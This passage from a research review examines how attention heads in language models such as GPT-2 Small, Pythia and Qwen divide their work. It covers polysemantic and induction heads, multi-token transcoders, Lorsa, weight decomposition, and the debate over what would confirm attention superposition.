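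Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours also differ inside the head. They collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced the largest outputs, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which each varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters every time. This is only weak evidence, because these directions do not necessarily affect attention. But the researchers also found few examples that fitted none of the three behaviours, so there is a good case that the head is polysemantic.

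The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a narrower range than individual examples implied. In those examples, QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head would connect any year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers found the limit by trying different years in the same prompt, and would have missed it if they had looked only at examples where the behaviour occurred.

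The answer-selection head, by contrast, seemed to do something similar across very different passages. In earlier work, it had attended to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the ordinary passages that activated it most contained such a question. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters to suggest separate behaviours. In both a sentiment-classification function and a dialogue between two speakers, the head seemed to match a token that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to repeat the relevant content, and then copy that content.

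It is hard to say whether this is one behaviour or many similar ones, especially as different features are active in each case. To investigate, Luger and colleagues took the "correct answer" feature and searched for other features that became similar to it after passing through the head's key weights. The closest were other features for relevant content, even though they pointed in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream. The head therefore treats several features as similar that the rest of the model keeps separate. By contrast, the features that the line-width head matched most strongly with a year feature were all about years.

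This is a better way to count behaviours than asking an annotator whether a set of examples looks related, because it depends on what the head can distinguish. The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single broad role, but they are not fully convinced because they have examined only a handful of cases. They also lack a description precise enough to test on every example.

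The researchers had a much more precise hypothesis for a third head, in the middle layers, which they call the same-set suppression head. It seemed to attend to whatever did not belong. For example, at "Madrid" it attended to the footballer Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

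The head's weights help explain this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions). After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47, which lowers the cities' attention scores. For foreign cities, the average is 0.01, so their scores stay roughly unchanged.

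On ordinary text, however, the pattern was unclear. Some passages that activated the head were not about places, and others mentioned places from a single region, with no odd one out. In one passage, the head attended for no apparent reason from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. But the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia features onto that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

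This supports the hypothesis, but not as strongly as the test sentences do. When Luger and colleagues tried the other African countries, the median attention was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below the original 0.87. They conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. A 98% success rate on sentences written to fit a hypothesis is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it does not show how much of the head's activity the mechanism explains.

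### Why several jobs do not imply superposition

Researchers usually explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. Luger and colleagues argue that polysemantic heads are not the attention equivalent of these neurons, because a head can write in many directions while a neuron writes in only one.

Suppose a neuron responds both to years and to long words. Its output is always the same vector, multiplied by a larger or smaller number, so later layers can distinguish years from long words only by also using the outputs of other neurons. The information is then spread over several neurons, which is superposition.

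A single attention head can do several jobs without help from other heads, because it can write the information for each job in a different direction. The head writes `W_OV x_k`, and what it reads from a year can differ from what it reads from the start of a long word. Suppose W_OV maps the information about years to a vector u and the information about words to an orthogonal vector v. A later component that reads along u will then receive only the information about years. With 64 or 128 dimensions to write in, a head has room for many such jobs.

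The jobs must also not disrupt each other's attention patterns. This seems easy for the line-width head, because each job begins at a different kind of token (a newline, the last three digits of a year, or the end of a long word), so the head does not need to do two of them at the same position.

If this argument is right, and the algebra gives little reason to doubt it, then finding polysemantic heads cannot establish that attention superposition exists. Even if 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several jobs, each job might belong to only one head. A polysemantic head may also share some of its jobs with other heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head shares any of its jobs, and they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. As a more direct test of polysemanticity, they propose replacing the line-width head with three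 heads that do one job each and checking that together they reproduce its output.

### Are induction heads mainly induction heads?

Some heads may still have one main job, and induction heads are the obvious candidates. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a critic argued that Elhage and colleagues had described these heads only on text where induction happens, and that the heads also do an unknown amount of other work. Olah, who had worked on the original research, moderately disagreed and replied that most are "at least primarily induction heads". He thought previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, were an even clearer example.

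Olah's evidence came from looking informally at how the heads behave on many random passages. Olah acknowledged that this was not rigorous, but it does cover ordinary text. Olah also distinguished between a head that does several things and a head that researchers have described badly. If a supposed golden-retriever detector responds to floppy ears on several breeds, the researchers misidentified what it detects, but it still detects one thing. The critic had cited experiments showing that induction heads do more than match a single token, but later agreed that these were not evidence about whether the heads have unrelated jobs.

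More recent findings fit this distinction, and all describe variations on induction. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound instead of a repeated word, but its OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads attend more to the most recent earlier match and others to the first, while some are influenced by the tokens before the match.

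*Some common confusion about induction heads* is more cautious. It describes the standard mechanism as probably the best short account of what these heads do, but notes that they also use many other paths through the model whose function is unclear. It leaves open whether the standard account is mostly true or covers only a small part of what they do.

A head with one dominant job may be good enough for many purposes. Olah argued that its other behaviours would interfere only mildly with an analysis of the main one. Olah also expected important attention features to have a head mostly to themselves, and less important ones to share heads. If so, induction heads are a favourable case, and success in explaining them is only weak evidence about the average head.

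### Narrow tasks and single prompts

Olah was much more worried about conclusions drawn from narrow tasks. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and soon had a partial explanation. The explanation did not hold on the full range of training text, where the components that seemed to do arithmetic did other things, often as their main activity.

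The same caution applies to the line-width and answer-selection heads. The original experiments may have been sound, but the heads' names describe what they do on the tasks researchers chose. Predictions based on those names would often be wrong for other text.

A safer claim is that a head contributed to a particular output on a particular prompt. Researchers can test this by removing or editing the head, and the result holds whatever the head does on other prompts. For instance, head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small helps to copy digits, even though it also helps to complete web addresses.

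Negative results need more care because removing a head may have little effect if other heads do the same job, as they seemed to on the Aunt Sally prompt. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* compares heads that copy exact tokens with heads that copy the meaning of words. Removing the token-copying heads harmed the copying of nonsense most, while removing the meaning-copying heads harmed translation and the naming of synonyms and antonyms. But removing either group had little effect on how well Llama-2-7b copied ordinary English words, because the other group could still do the job.

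## Are attention features spread across heads, and can they be separated?

A head that performs several functions may perform each one without help from other heads, so evidence that heads share a function has to come from methods that examine a whole layer. Groups at Anthropic, Fudan University and the interpretability company Goodfire have each split attention into units that can span several heads. Their results make it likely that some attention behaviours involve more than one head. They have not shown that a real language model stores more attention features than it has heads, and researchers disagree about what evidence would show this.

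### Multi-token transcoders

An ordinary transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output one token at a time. Jermyn and colleagues extended the idea to attention with the multi-token transcoder, which predicts an attention layer's output from the residual stream that enters the layer. Each feature i works in three steps:

1. At every source token k, an encoder computes the feature's activation, a_i(k), as in an SAE.
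2. The feature moves to later tokens along its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the model's own heads: `P_i(q,k) = sum over h of m_ih A_h(q,k)`. Training sets the weights m_ih.
3. At the destination token q, a decoder writes the feature's direction d_i, scaled by the amount that arrives: `output(q) = sum over i of d_i × (sum over k of P_i(q,k) a_i(k))`.

As an invented example, suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at "Sally", and the current token gives "Sally" 0.6 of its attention in one head and 0.2 in another. If the feature weights these heads by 1 and 0.5, its own attention pattern has a value of 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 at "Sally", and the current token receives 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from that position.

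Anthropic trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features were easy to interpret. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had almost the same weights.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed 2 to 4 times the L0 of the first to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. The team called these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

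### Does a better fit prove superposition?

The multi-token transcoder combines attention patterns in the same way as Anthropic's toy model of January 2024. Jermyn and colleagues think this makes the comparison more informative. The shared method also builds the toy model's assumption into the test, because the transcoder can represent collaboration only as a mixture of patterns. A mixture might fit better for reasons unrelated to superposition.

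Suppose two heads both copy names, but one favours the latest mention and the other favours the first, as some induction heads do. A single feature can describe this copying if it can use both heads' attention patterns. If each feature is limited to one head, the transcoder needs two features for the same job, which doubles the L0. However, the two heads share one behaviour, so they are not storing more behaviours than there are heads.

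The unrestricted version also has more numbers to adjust, and some of them can be negative. Many of its features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Two real heads could produce this effect by writing opposite vectors, but Jermyn and colleagues did not know what purpose it served.

The comparison is evidence against the simplest picture, in which every feature belongs to a single head, because the restriction would then have done little harm. It does not show whether the heads share behaviours to save space or for some other reason.

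In a second experiment, the team looked for sharing between layers by training SAEs on value vectors, which contain what each head reads from a token before its output weights are applied. They trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both. At equal normalised MSE, the joint SAE's L0 was about half the combined L0 of the two separate SAEs. Jermyn and colleagues considered this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

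A more ordinary explanation, however, is that heads in layers 4 and 10 may read the same feature from the same token, because the residual stream carries information forward. The joint SAE counts that feature once, while the separate SAEs count it twice. If every feature appeared in both layers, the L0 would fall by half even if each head worked independently. The researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which makes overlap more likely than in two layers chosen at random.

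### Replacing the attention layer

Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain how those patterns form. Anthropic first tried an "attention replacement layer", which had many more heads than the original layer and learned its own attention patterns to imitate the original layer's output. Ideally, each new head would hold one attention feature.

It is hard to separate unrelated behaviours without also breaking up a behaviour that needs many dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues found a penalty that does this in theory. For each head, it multiplies the sum of the singular values of W_QK by the same sum for W_OV, and raises the product to a power between 0.5 and 1.

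With a power of 0.75 and every singular value equal to 1, two unrelated skip-trigrams in one head have a penalty of (2 × 2)^0.75, or about 2.8. Two rank-1 heads have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty separates the skip-trigrams. For an induction behaviour whose QK circuit has rank 3 and whose OV circuit has rank 4, the penalty favours a single head, because it is 12^0.75, or about 6.4, for one head and 12 for twelve rank-1 heads, one for each combination.

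In practice, the layer was hard to train. Some of its heads implemented specific skip-trigrams or seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers struggled to scale the layer to large numbers of heads and had no clear measure for comparing the many possible designs. They still thought the approach could probably work, though not easily.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

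He and colleagues made a similar replacement trainable by fixing part of the design in advance. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) consists of thousands of small heads, here called units, whose OV circuits all have rank 1. A unit computes an attention pattern as an ordinary head does, but it reads only one number from each token and writes in only one direction:

`z(q) = sum over k of A(q,k) (w_v · x_k)` and `output(q) = z(q) w_o`

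At each token, Lorsa keeps only the units with the largest z. It keeps 64 of about 6,000 units per layer for Pythia-160M, and 128 of about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The QK circuits are less simple, and performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave them fewer dimensions than the original heads have. This is consistent with Anthropic's trouble with rank-1 QK features. He and colleagues therefore kept the full dimension and saved parameters by having groups of units share query and key weights. The 6,000 units in a Pythia layer have only 96 separate QK circuits, so many units score tokens identically.

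In one comparison of training set-ups, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and 12.4% when the researchers fixed its QK weights to those of the original heads. They take this as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original QK weights lack, but the difference is small.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each unit from examples and then predict its behaviour on other text. In 24 comparisons with SAE features, Lorsa units scored better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Individual units can be narrow. On "36+62=", for example, three units in Llama-3.1-8B fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

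He and colleagues also estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit in Pythia-160M. About half the units got at least 90% of their output from one head. A quarter needed two heads to reach that level, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. The paper's main text cites the same analysis but says that only about 25% of units extend over several heads. The larger estimate, that about half do, depends on the 90% cutoff, since a unit that got 89% of its output from one head would count as using more than one.

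### Attribution graphs with Lorsa

He's group has since combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders in "complete replacement models", which replace both the attention and MLP layers. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of the Neuronpedia website could draw attribution graphs from such a model of Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include Lorsa units and list the pairs of query-side and key-side features that contribute most to a unit's attention (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

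This brings something like QK attributions to an open model, for units that may not match individual heads. But the attention patterns are Lorsa's, learned by imitating the layer's output. A graph can therefore correctly explain why a Lorsa unit attends to a token even if the original heads produce the same output in a different way. Neither Neuronpedia page reports how closely the replacement matches Qwen3-1.7B.

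Lorsa has helped researchers find behaviours that had not been described before. The ICLR 2026 version of He and colleagues' paper reports "subtoken induction heads", which continue repeated sequences of characters instead of whole tokens. It also describes an early but successful attempt to replace all of a toy transformer with sparse parts.

### The trouble with rank-1 outputs

Luger and colleagues' objection to attention-output SAEs also applies to Lorsa and multi-token transcoders. Features in both methods also have rank-1 OV circuits, so a single copying behaviour is split across many features. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues list separate units for induction on last names, abbreviations, words after "and" or "with", and Italian text. Three units in layer 6 have the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses".

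A layer can have far more Lorsa units than heads, but this is evidence of superposition only if each unit is a separate behaviour. In a layer with 12 heads and 6,000 units, a single induction head might account for hundreds of the units without help from any other head.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for natural sizes of attention features by grouping transcoder features with similar weights over the heads. They had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between the two kinds. If the model itself has this structure, there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting or merging behaviours, and the number of features depends partly on the researcher's choice.

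### Splitting the weights

Goodfire's method avoids building a replacement layer. Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's own weights, writing each matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts:

`W ≈ sum over c of u_c v_c^T`

Part c reads along v_c and writes along u_c. The query weights of all the heads in a layer form one stacked matrix, so u_c can have entries in every head.

A second network estimates how much each part matters at each token, from 0 to 1. Removing any combination of parts that score 0, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. Training tests this on random combinations and on combinations that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible, hence the name "adversarial parameter decomposition". Without this requirement, the method could invent a special part for every text, which would reproduce the output but reveal nothing about how the model works.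 Further penalties favour parts that matter on few tokens.

The test model had 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. When the researchers kept only the parts with non-zero scores, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that higher loss after about 12% of its training.

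Deliberately harmful removals did much more damage. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Removing supposedly unimportant parts gave a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and about 25 after 160 steps. They do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible removal, but they would like this one to be considerably more robust.

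### One behaviour in several heads

The clearest example is attention to recent tokens. Head 1 in layer 1 is a typical previous-token head and gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Query part 316 and key part 329 have their largest weights in this head but also have substantial weights in other heads. They are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively.

Together they add the following amount to the score of head h:

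`(v_Q · x_q) (v_K · x_k) × (u_Q,h^T R u_K,h)`

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Only the last of the three factors differs between heads. In several heads, the last factor for this pair is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing query part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that favoured them, while removing any other query part had no noticeable effect on average attention.

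This is strong evidence that one part of the weights influences several heads, but weaker evidence that the heads work together. If several heads read the same direction on the query side, their query weights for that direction form a single rank-1 matrix when stacked, whatever the heads do with the result. Part 316 reads something that is present at nearly every token, so six heads with separate functions could all depend on it. The penalty on frequent use would not separate them either, because six parts that are always active would be penalized more than one.

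Several heads may attend to the same place because together their OV circuits can read more information from it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads read from, giving more weight to those in which the data varies most. The overlap was about what they would expect from random matrices, or slightly less. Each head can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads can collect more information from the previous token than one could. The researchers describe this evidence as weak. If they are right, the layer runs one behaviour on several heads in parallel to increase its capacity, rather than to fit in more behaviours than it has heads.

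Their other examples differ in how many heads they involve. Key part 119 responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. It interacts with query part 316 in almost every head, but at different distances, so some heads attend to a boundary a few tokens back and another attends to boundaries much further away. Query part 308, which responds to verbs such as "is" after "it" or "there", has negligible weight outside heads 3 and 5. The more specific behaviour is spread across fewer heads, but three examples are too few to establish a pattern.

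The number of parts does not indicate crowding either. Layer 1 has 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts. Even if all 63 extended to every head, each head's 128 dimensions could hold them at right angles, without superposition. Superposition could still occur among behaviours too rare for the decomposition to find, or through competition in the softmax.

### What would count as a confirmed example?

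Luger, Jermyn and colleagues published HeadVis in May 2026, a day before Goodfire published the web version of its paper. They suspect that some attention features extend over several heads, but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This need not be a retreat from April 2025, when Jermyn, Luger and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition. That earlier claim rested on how well a whole set of features fitted a layer, whereas a confirmed example would be one specific case that researchers have worked out.

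Luger and colleagues would accept as an example of attention superposition a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from a few heads together. They would also like to see a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. They exclude the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku decide where to break a line, because each of those heads makes sense by itself. They also doubt that the toy models, including Anthropic's own, reproduce anything that happens in real heads.

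Bushnaq and colleagues use a different test, since they reserve the term for layers with more computations than the heads that share them. The main candidates do differently depending on the standard:

| Candidate | Do several heads take part? | More behaviours than heads? | Hard to understand from one head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token parts 316 and 329 | Yes | Not shown | No, head 1 is recognisable alone |
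| Lorsa unit for induction on "you" | Yes, two heads about equally | Only if each copied word counts separately | No, both are known induction heads |
| Line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Anthropic's multi-token transcoder features | Probably, given the better fit | Yes, if each feature is a separate behaviour | Not tested case by case |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. Goodfire claims that computations extend over several heads, which Anthropic does not deny, and neither group says it has found a specific case that meets its own definition of superposition. He et al. are more confident that superposition occurs, but they count polysemantic heads as evidence, and a single head can be polysemantic without superposition.

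The two stricter standards can also conflict. The predicting and cancelling heads in Anthropic's 2023 toy model are misleading when read separately and clear when read together, so a similar pair in a language model could meet Luger and colleagues' standard. But the pair would fail Goodfire's test if the two heads perform only two steps between them. The HeadVis standard also depends on the tools available, because a head that seems obscure today may make sense once researchers have better features to describe it. Its advantage is that it directly addresses the practical worry that someone who studied one head would miss the behaviour.

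Part of the disagreement is about evidence, however, and larger models could help settle it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) presents a decomposition that works on models up to Qwen-3-8B by tying each part of the weights to a feature in the activations. When Cao et al. applied Goodfire's method to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a language model could not tell what the resulting parts had in common. It picked the odd example out of five 20% of the time, which is chance, compared with 62% for the new method. The new method also clearly outperformed Goodfire's on the output matrix of an attention layer in Qwen-3-8B, so Goodfire's results may not carry over to larger models.

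Cao and colleagues also examined the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify who received an object. They found parts that matched the known functions of individual heads, including one for repeated names in head 3.0 and one for induction in head 5.5, both of which feed into head 8.6. This shows that a decomposition can recover single-head behaviours without prior knowledge of them. But researchers had described that circuit head by head, so it is a poor place to look for behaviours that no single head reveals.
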